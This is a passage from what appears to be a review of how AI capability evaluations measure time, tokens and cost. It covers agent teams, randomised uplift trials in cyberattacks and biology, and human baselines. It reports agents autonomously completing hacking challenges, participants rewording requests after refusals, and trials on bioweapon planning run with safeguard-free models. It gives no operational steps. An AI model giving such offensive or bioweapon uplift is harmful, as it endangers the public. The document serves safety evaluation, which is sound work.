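On fourteen open-ended problems, several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they learned from their earlier work. By 100 million tokens, all four agents had fallen below that rate on the pooled results, so a fresh copy would have made better use of further tokens. One agent working on a packing puzzle fell below it at 38 million tokens. Three parallel sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Running the three sessions at once should also take about a third as long as the single long session.

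### Agents against people as the budget grows

RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, scored agents and human experts at several time budgets. The agents scored higher than the experts when both had little time, but lower when both had a lot. An evaluation with a single time limit could have ranked either group first, depending on the limit.

METR (2026), which proposes measuring this crossover in dollars, explains the pattern with an "apple-picking" model. In this model, agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and they find those quickly. A second run adds little because it mostly finds the same improvements as the first. An agent that outperforms a person on a $1,000 budget therefore may not do so on a $2,000 budget.

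METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500, for each 1% cut in training time. Six agent runs fell behind this human rate at budgets ranging from zero to about $3,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were already available.

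Liu and colleagues found the old pattern with one of those newer models. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 the problem from a past programming contest and compared them with the contestants' original submissions by elapsed time. The agents improved quickly, then levelled off within runs rated for up to 72 hours. The ten best contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. This comparison is demanding because the top ten are the people for whom the contest went best, and only this one contest compared agents and people by elapsed time.

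Less exceptional people may already have lost their advantage over agents at long budgets. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. If an agent is ahead at every budget, there is no crossover to measure. For that case, METR's review suggests dividing what a person spends to reach a given score by what the agent spends. The same ratio calculated in hours instead of dollars is a speed-up.

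### When agents work as a team

Unless a task is a simple list, someone has to divide it and put the pieces back together. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) measured the effects of this by asking agents to build whole programs, either alone or with permission to delegate to up to 20 helpers, and scoring the results with hidden tests. Tasks from NL2Repo come with a written specification, and those from ProgramBench also include a working copy of the program to imitate. Each row covers 30 randomly drawn tasks, and the costs for the two later models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.

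| Benchmark and model | Minutes, alone / team | Cost, alone / team | Tests passed, alone / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.6 / 19.3 | $3.02 / $11.56 | 67.7% / 70.6% |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.3 / 40.2 | $5.69 / $18.32 | 76.2% / 77.4% |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 18.0 / 24.0 | $1.77 / $5.52 | 69.5% / 71.0% |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.8 / 52.4 | $5.50 / $14.30 | 79.5% / 84.2% |

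The largest speed-up was 1.4 times, and two of the four teams took longer than the agent working alone, though one of them by less than a minute. Two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, so the small gains in score are weak evidence about any single task. The structure of the work explains part of the difference between the benchmarks. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so helper agents that write modules in parallel pass tests early. ProgramBench's tests need a complete program, so none pass until the main agent has written the file that connects the modules.

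Some of the gain from using a team of agents is just the result of extra checking. On sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks, helpers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points at almost four times the cost. A one-sentence instruction telling a single agent to begin by testing the original program thoroughly raised the score by 6.7 points at one and a half times the cost, although a few tasks account for much of that average gain. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before stopping, the gain from helpers shrank to 2.8 points.

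Teams can also be much slower than one agent. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with their own software for managing teams. The teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. When the lead agent waited for each worker to finish, a team took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent. Letting the lead keep working while the workers ran cut this to as little as 1.4 times. Under the loosest instructions, however, it also lowered the score by about 6 points, because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers had. The most efficient teams used workers only to explore the program before any agent wrote code.

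When the parts of a task depend on each other, coordinating several agents can produce a worse result than using one, so a time score can be badly misleading. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), a team of Claude Code agents was the fastest and cheapest of four set-ups on complex software projects, at 680 seconds and $0.38, but it passed only 16.3% of the tests, fewer than agents working in sequence. The paper's own method, which gives closely connected files to the same agent, improved speed, cost and pass rate together. *Claim Plane* (2026) found a similar trade-off with pairs of coding agents. Working in parallel took an estimated 134 seconds, against 181 in series, but was the least reliable arrangement when the agents' edits conflicted.

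In *AgentRoom* (2026), elapsed time stayed at nine to ten minutes as the number of agents changed. On one coding task, an AI judge gave a single agent's work 0.544 out of 1. Merging the separate work of two agents used twice the computing and scored 0.456. Two agents who could see each other's edits as they worked scored 0.669, but adding a third lowered the score to 0.553. One task is too little to establish the best team size, but it shows that doubling the copies can lower quality without saving time.

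The task itself can have an even larger effect. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with computing effort held equal. A team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent in financial analysis, where the work divides easily. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

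An evaluator can combine the two uses of copies by running several small teams and keeping the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tried this with 100 agents that each worked for 12 hours on tasks where a program could score every attempt. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team that large.

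The reason is a trade-off between the quality of attempts and their number. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + a_N × σ

where a_N is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred. Replacing 100 agents with ten teams therefore gives up about one standard deviation, and it pays if teamwork raises the mean by more than that. On a browser-hacking task scored from 0 to 16, lone agents averaged 3.75 with a standard deviation of 0.75, and teams averaged 5.40. The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 agents by 17%. A single large team has a high mean but only one attempt.

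Wang and colleagues also compared adding agents with adding hours. On a machine-learning task, letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Adding a second agent for the same 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. Both options use 12 agent-hours, but the two agents scored higher and finished in half the time. Testing only one agent, even for twice as long, would not reveal this gain.

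### What to report

Evaluators should report success against elapsed time, tokens, money and the number of copies, because the same runs can support opposite conclusions depending on the measure. After five minutes on NL2Repo, teams of agents in Lyu and colleagues' study had passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for lone agents. After $2 of spending, lone agents had passed 62% and teams 18%. An evaluator should give more weight to the comparison by time if an attacker must finish before a flaw is repaired, and to the comparison by spending if the attacker has little money.

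Evaluators can use one set of runs to estimate the results for different numbers of copies. Wang and colleagues ran each task many times and, for each number of copies, averaged the best score over every subset of that many runs. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best is 5.4 for one copy, 7.1 for two and 9 for five. The same method works for pass/fail results, but evaluators have to apply it to each task before averaging across tasks, or the average will hide the impossible ones. The method also can't predict the result of a hundred copies from five runs.

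AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one beyond which more computing doesn't let them complete harder tasks. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. METR's review also recommends telling agents their budget in advance, because someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day. An agent's progress on the first day of a week-long run may therefore understate what it could have done with a one-day limit.

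Cost estimates should include more than the cost of running the model. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, computing for experiments made up 70–90% of the total cost, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. Where tokens are the main expense, falling prices let more people afford high-budget results, and an evaluator who has published the token count can update the cost without repeating the test.

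## Randomised trials in hacking

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it. Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 participants in skill tiers ranging from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Only half had access to AI.

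The participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of capture-the-flag questions that led through a complete operation. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The time limit was eight hours. Participants with AI used it as a chatbot, asking for advice and then carrying out the attack themselves. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

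On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant in any skill tier.

A trial of this size can't measure an 18-point gain precisely. Suppose 80 of the participants were novices, split equally between the two groups, and 8 finished the easiest chain without AI and 15 with it. The gain would be 17.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 37.

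AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to a mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. Learning the basics from a chatbot improves a novice's time score, but being motivated to try for eight hours instead of giving up after one may not. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

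### Why the speed-ups are hard to read

Among participants who finished, the trial measured speed-ups of 2.2 for novices and 1.4 for technical participants, but neither was statistically significant. With 8 finishers in one group and 15 in the other, as in the invented example, a measured speed-up of 2.2 would be compatible with a true speed-up anywhere from roughly 1 (no effect) to more than 5, assuming finishing times are exponentially distributed. The gap between 2.2 and 1.4 is even less certain than either figure, so it is only a hint that novices gain more speed than technical people. More finishers would make the estimates more precise but would not remove the bias from leaving out everyone who ran out of time.

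Refusals also affected the timings. Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused, and 40% of those people (one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The time they spent rewording requests counts as time with AI, so the speed-ups describe these models with their safeguards on and may understate what an attacker could gain from a model that never refuses. Some people may also have failed because of refusals, and their lost hours would not appear in the finishers' times.

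Timing each question separately would have given more data, because many more people answer the first question than finish the chain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used another method, which works even if nobody finishes. It measured how long people with a newer model took to match the eight-hour performance of people with an older one. The group with the newer model took about 4.4 hours of active work, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A hacking trial could do the same by counting the questions each group had answered by each hour.

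### The same challenges, with an agent

A few months later, RAND gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run commands on a computer by itself (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only to work around processes that had hung.

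On the harder chains, this is at least an eightfold speed-up for anyone who would eventually have succeeded without the agent, because nearly all the human participants had still not succeeded after eight hours. There is no finite speed-up for people who would never have succeeded without it.

At least one of the runs behind these times and costs didn't start from scratch. The model found progress that a different model had already made on the target and built on it, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a danger in its own right, because an agent could exploit a system that its owner had only partly repaired after an earlier attack.

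No novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, which is plausible given how simple the prompts were. A trial would still be useful, because a novice might not recognise a hung process or know when the agent had gone wrong.

Between the trial and the retest, the models improved, an agent replaced the chatbot, and the human went from carrying out the attack to supervising it. RAND changed all three at once, so its results can't show how much each one mattered. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would show how much was due to the agent, and giving novices the newer models as chatbots would show how much was due to the models.

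In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave a chat assistant to 41 of the 95 contestants in a university hacking contest and recorded how they used it over 24 hours. They also ran four kinds of autonomous agent, each with three Claude models, on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent cost about $96 to run and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. Advanced agents needed only about a fifth of the cumulative running time.

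Tang and colleagues found that the main obstacle for people with the assistant was often their own prompting, not the model's reasoning. Novices in particular wrote vague requests or repeated the same one, hoping for a better answer. Contestants also complained of refusals, which the agents did not encounter. This suggests that RAND's chatbot users got less out of their models than an agent would have.

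With the weaker models, all four kinds of agent did about equally badly, so a good agent could not make up for a weak model. Stronger models also did better in AISI's 32-step test on a simulated company network, where the average number of steps completed with the same token budget rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6. The most likely explanation for RAND's retest is therefore that the models had become good enough for an agent to work without a skilled person, and that taking the person out of most of the work then removed a bottleneck.

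### Which score would have given warning

A safety team would not have foreseen the retest's results from either the completion rates or the speed-ups in RAND's trial. On the harder chains, the completion rate was close to zero with and without AI, and too few participants finished for their times to be compared. A reader could reasonably have concluded that novices were still unable to carry out such attacks. RAND published these results in May 2026, but they were already out of date because the retest measured what AI could do in April.

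An AI-alone condition, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for uplift studies, would probably have been more informative. It is also easy enough to repeat whenever a new model comes out, whereas the human trial took five months. Even if the 2025 models had failed every chain, the number of steps each model completed could have shown how quickly models were getting closer to completing one.

Tests that grade tasks by how long they take people showed rapid improvement. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The previous November, it had estimated 8 months. At the faster rate, the horizon would more than triple between August 2025, the date RAND gives for the chatbots in its trial, and April 2026. That was a good reason not to rely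 on a trial of older models, although it couldn't have been used to predict when a model would complete a particular attack chain.

In the retest, pass/fail was the more striking score, because almost nobody had completed the harder chains before and the agent completed all of them. But a better model would also solve every challenge, only faster and at lower cost, so pass/fail can't measure further progress on these challenges.

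Sperisen and colleagues conclude that evaluators need harder tests with active defenders, who can detect an intruder and respond. Their challenges used passive targets, so an attacker lost nothing by being slow. With a defender present, an attack that takes an hour may succeed where the same attack spread over eight hours would fail. Such a test would be more realistic but more expensive, and the result would depend on the defenders' skill.

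### Skilled attackers

RAND's estimates were larger for novices than for technical participants, but a much bigger comparison found the opposite. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, held a three-day contest with 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Overall, the AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the time available. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

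The contest was not a randomised trial, so teams that chose to use agents may have differed from the others in skill or effort. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* presents the results as advice for security executives. Still, an agent that quickly pursues many leads may well be most useful to people who can tell which ones are worth following.

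Part of the disagreement may come from what "novice" means. In Tang and colleagues' contest, people who knew little about hacking but a lot about using AI achieved competitive scores, while people with intermediate hacking knowledge who were new to AI solved few challenges. A trial that sorts participants only by hacking skill mixes experienced AI users with new ones, so its results may depend on the share of experienced users in each tier. That share has presumably grown since 2025.

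Hack The Box measured speed by fixing the time limit and counting completed tasks. Unfinished attempts are less of a problem with this method, since every team has a score at the end. But a team that spends two days on one difficult challenge gets credit for a single task, and a team that finishes all 36 early can't score any higher.

Other studies divide scores by time instead. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) describes an experiment by Basque and colleagues in which 48 people worked with AI to understand unfamiliar programs. The researchers divided each participant's score by the time taken, and the resulting "understanding rate" distinguished self-described experts from novices. The rate is the same for someone who scores 50 in one hour and someone who scores 100 in two. That's reasonable if partial understanding is useful, but not if an attack requires full understanding.

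Some of the evidence comes from too few people to show how a typical novice would do. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared contestants in a hacking competition with one systems engineer who had never hacked before and was using an AI agent for the first time. It recorded time, attempts and time per attempt. The engineer solved four of the five challenges and failed the other, which only one in four of the contestants had solved.

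None of these studies randomly assigned expert attackers to work with or without AI, although experts are the people for whom a time score matters most. The closest study involving professionals, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* by Lin, Jones and colleagues, compared ten security professionals with several agents at finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, placed second overall. The study did not measure how much faster an expert would work with an agent.

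### Trials with defenders

Time is easier to measure in defence than in attack. An analyst who investigates an alert reaches a verdict within minutes, right or wrong, so almost every attempt has a finishing time. Researchers can report speed and accuracy separately.

Microsoft has run several such trials of its own products. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) found that an AI assistant improved administrators' accuracy by 35% and reduced their time by 30%, a 1.4-fold speed-up. On tasks with free-form answers, their time fell by 61%, a speed-up of about 2.6-fold, and they identified about two and a half times as many relevant facts.

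The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported comparable gains for security analysts. In its study of more than 140 analysts, which IT Brief New Zealand describes as randomised, those with AI investigated two kinds of alert 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. The alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* identifies the tool as Dropzone AI, a commercial product. The size of the speed-up depends on what "faster" means. If the time fell by 45–61%, analysts with AI worked about 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast, but if their rate of work rose by that much, they worked only about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast.

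A later Microsoft trial shows how a speed-up can have a source other than faster work. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 professional analysts to sort 25 emails that users had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second group had an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group had the same order but did not know an AI had chosen it.

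In the main result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. They took 11% less time overall, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.47), and they spent 53% more time on each malicious email. Bono calculated the 6.5 by assuming that analysts would skip every email the agent had judged harmless. Only about 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so skipping the rest saves a lot of work. Skipping accounted for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%.

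The figure also holds only if the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the original 93 emails. Bono therefore planted errors in the queues to see how analysts would respond. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. The gain falls from 6.5 to 3.1 if the agent catches only 80% of malicious emails, 20% of the emails it flags are harmless, and 20% of the queue is malicious.

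## Randomised trials in biology

Participants in the hacking trials spent nearly all their hours working, so those who worked faster finished sooner. Biology projects, by contrast, include long waits for cells to grow, materials to arrive or another laboratory to send results. A model can shorten the reading and planning between these waits, but it does not make cells grow faster.

Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, which people usually learn by watching someone and then practising. When Hong and colleagues asked the novices in their laboratory trial what had helped them most, both groups ranked YouTube above any single AI model.

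Safety also makes it harder to measure how long a dangerous project would take, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make something dangerous and must use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Hong and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that did not form one continuous project, and they supplied the laboratory and reagents. Their timings therefore leave out ordering materials, equipping a laboratory and joining the steps together. AI might speed up those parts of a project either more or less than the tasks in the trial.

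### Trials with written answers

Trials that ask only for written answers avoid the waiting involved in lab work. The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) recorded how long participants took as well as the quality of their answers. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each participant answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

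GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved either group time on the questions, which took 20 to 30 minutes on average. The experts' larger gain may have come partly from their version of GPT-4, which did not refuse dangerous questions.

The time result is hard to interpret because participants decided when their answers were good enough. Someone who finds the main facts sooner may use the spare minutes to write more, and answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and more detailed. The five-hour limit probably mattered little, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish. A more informative measure would have been the time people took to reach a fixed standard, such as the score of 8 out of 10 that OpenAI treated as a sign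 of increased concern.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, came closer to this by asking participants for their best answer every 30 minutes. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with time limits from 1.5 hours for a single question to 13 hours for a long design exercise in virology. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned to work either with or without AI throughout.

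With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4.

Scores in the AI group improved over several hours on most of the problem sets, while scores without AI hardly changed. *LLM Novice Uplift*, a summary by Scale AI, which co-ran the study, adds that the AI group's advantage often grew as people spent longer on a task. If scores without AI have levelled off, more time would not close the gap, so no finite speed-up can describe it. A short time limit would also have understated the gain in accuracy. However, the stopping rule may have exaggerated the levelling off, because participants could stop once they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly answer.

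The exception was the 13-hour exercise, where people scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper on which the exercise was based. They suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because AI would otherwise have helped people find the paper.

Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that included an expert comparison. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 0.28 and the experts 0.22, but the novices were allowed up to 90 minutes per question, three to six times as long as the experts' 15 to 30. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.49, while novices with AI scored 0.25.

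### Trials in a laboratory

These results left open whether a novice could turn good advice into a working experiment. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the people who ran the trial that Hong and colleagues describe, this question became pressing in early 2025, after OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

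*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took at least three days because each of the first two ended with an overnight incubation. Five participants had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. Everyone was allowed two attempts.

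On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without had done so. A laboratory test then detected the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without, so one person in each group had completed every step without making the protein. An evaluator who timed people only until they finished the last step would have counted both as successes.

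The researchers did not treat time as an outcome, but they published each participant's results day by day. If every stage took one day, each group spent 18 days in the laboratory, or 6 days per completed experiment without AI and 4.5 with it. This is a 1.3-fold speed-up, even though no stage became shorter. The difference comes entirely from one extra person finishing, so the result illustrates how AI could save time in biology but is very weak evidence that it does.

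Two features of the pilot may have reduced the apparent benefit of AI. Experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck, and AI users said long answers slowed them down. So many people succeeded without AI that the researchers recommend making future tasks harder, for example by limiting the time, which would make time a condition of the test rather than an outcome.

Hong and colleagues reported a much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Its 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%),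 as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues planned to analyse time as an exploratory outcome, meaning it could suggest an effect but was not the main test. The averages below are restricted means, in calendar days.

| Task | Succeeded, internet / AI | Average days, internet / AI | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% / 82% | 14.5 / 11.3 | 53 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% / 69% | 39.3 / 33.3 | 53 |
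| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% / 16% | 41.8 / 42.2 | 44 |
| Production of a harmless virus (core) | 12% / 18% | 37.0 / 35.6 | 39 |
| RNA measurement | 7% / 10% | 22.9 / 22.1 | 23 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% / 5.2% | 51.9 / 52.0 | 53 |

In every row, the group that succeeded more often also had the shorter average time, partly because each failure counts as the full number of days. On the harder tasks, so few people succeeded that the averages are close to the maximum, and a real speed-up among those few would barely change them. Only the cell culture difference is statistically significant.

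For pipetting, the result depended on the choice of statistical test. The median participant with AI succeeded after about two days, compared with three without it. A test of the whole time-to-success curves found a significant difference (P = 0.016), but a comparison of the restricted means did not (P = 0.36). About a fifth of participants never succeeded, and because each was counted as 53 days, they account for most of both means.

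The trial's schedule also made its timings coarse. Participants could work only four hours a day, five days a week. Saving an hour of reading doesn't shorten a task if the cells won't be ready until the next morning, but it can shorten it by a whole day if it lets someone start an overnight step before the session ends. In the cloning task, participants sent samples away for sequencing and waited up to 24 hours for the results, however quickly they had done the rest.

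AI seems to have helped people start tasks more than finish them. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. In cloning, people with AI requested their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Measuring only the time to the first request would have shown a speed-up on a task where the AI group did slightly worse.

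The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it on the core tasks, but both were far lower. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The upper end of that range still makes a very large benefit unlikely for novices with those models.

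Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with several of the same models, so model quality alone can't explain the difference. A novice at the bench has to recognise a wrong answer, describe what has happened and carry out the advice by hand. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, and people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Practice with AI, or better ways of showing a technique, might therefore increase the effect. Newer models might too, as neither laboratory trial tested any of the 2026 models.

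### Developers' planning trials

AI developers mostly test plans, since these take days rather than months and need no laboratory. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes a trial by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

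The trial set a time limit but did not score speed, so a person who finished a good plan in three hours would have received the same score as one who needed both days.

Anthropic ran two further trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in an April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). One trial tested virology protocols, and the other tested plans for a catastrophic biological attack. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial online summary of the card, describes the participants in such trials as PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise. Graders judged that no attack plan both showed high uplift from the model and could credibly be carried out.

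In the virology trial, people with Mythos Preview wrote protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with the earlier Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2* of the same summary. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The even older Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6, with an average of 5.6, so a difference of about one failure between models may mean little.

A pass/fail score would show no progress between these models. But if critical failures were independent and followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the chance of a protocol without any would be

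e^(−6.6) ≈ 0.14% with Opus 4.6

e^(−4.3) ≈ 1.4% with Mythos Preview

That is a tenfold increase, but a trial with a few dozen participants would probably produce no successes with either model. Counting failures therefore gives earlier warning than waiting for the first complete protocol.

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on tests run by people, in which models had failed to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice.

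The natural measure of uplift for well-resourced groups is how many weeks or months a model would save their experts, but none of the trials described here can provide it. A two-day planning exercise can show that a plan is better, but it can't show how long the expert would have needed to reach the same quality without the model, unless some participants keep working until they reach it.

Asking people to estimate the time saved takes less work than measuring it. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how long each task would have taken them in the other condition. A novice who has never solved such a problem without AI can only guess. An expert who has done similar projects can guess better, but is still guessing about work that never took place. A developer who reports months saved should therefore say whether anyone timed the work both with and without AI.

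### When the laboratory sets the pace

Sceptics of time scores in biology can argue that AI changes little even if it speeds up planning, because laboratory work limits the total time saved (Amdahl's law). This argument is strong if AI speeds up only the planning.

The reply is that the amount of waiting isn't fixed, because every failed attempt has to be repeated. Suppose that preparation takes w days, each attempt takes D days that nobody can shorten, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The expected time is

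w + D/p

If an experiment takes 10 days of preparation and 14 days per attempt, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the expected time to a first success is 80 days. An AI that makes preparation ten times as fast reduces this to 71 days, a speed-up of 1.1. An AI that instead doubles the chance of success reduces it to 45 days, a speed-up of 1.8, even though the cells grow no faster.

Some evidence from the laboratory trials suggests that people need fewer attempts with AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who succeeded at cell culture needed a median of three attempts with AI and four without. For pipetting, the medians were five with AI and eight without, but for each of the other three tasks they were two in both groups. These medians leave out people who never succeeded, so they can mislead in the same way as completion times that include only people who finished. The Los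 Alamos result points in the same direction but depends on one person.

The critical failures in Anthropic's virology trial can also be converted into time. If each failure took a separate two-week experiment to discover, 2.3 fewer failures would save about four and a half weeks. The saving would be much smaller if one experiment exposed several failures at once, or if an experienced biologist could spot them without running an experiment.

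How much a group gains from fewer failures depends on how many attempts it can run at the same time. With five simultaneous attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% if each has a 20% chance of success, and 92% if each has a 40% chance. That improvement cuts the expected laboratory time from 21 days to 15, saving 6 days, whereas someone who has to make one attempt after another would save 35. So AI that prevents failures saves the most time for people with little equipment and few materials. But the calculation assumes that attempts fail independently. If all five rest on the same misunderstanding, extra incubators won't help, and advice that corrects it could save a well-equipped group just as much time.

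Experts would probably gain less than novices from help with avoiding routine mistakes, because they make fewer of them. They might gain more on unfamiliar problems, where even experts fail repeatedly but can use the advice better than novices can. Neither laboratory trial included experts, so these are guesses.

Even a large benefit in the laboratory might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This suggests that they saw other obstacles outside the laboratory.

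Repeating a full laboratory trial for every new model isn't practical. The Los Alamos researchers estimate that designing, approving and running one could take weeks to months. They suggest using a few large trials to find out where AI helps, then building cheaper tests of those steps. To support a time score, the trials should separately record hours of work, days of waiting and the reason for each failed attempt. Evaluators could then estimate how long the same work would take in a laboratory with different equipment, instead of reporting a speed-up that holds only for one schedule of four-hour sessions.

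## Timing human experts

For each randomised trial, researchers have to recruit a new comparison group that works without AI. In software and hacking, evaluators more often pay skilled people to do a set of tasks once, then compare each model with those results. They call the results a human baseline, meaning human performance measured on the same tasks under stated conditions.

Any error in the baseline carries over to the scores. If a model takes one hour on a job with a ten-hour baseline, the measured speed-up is 10. If a typical expert needs only four hours, the true speed-up is 4. Time horizons shift in the same way, because they are measured in hours of human work.

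### How METR times a task

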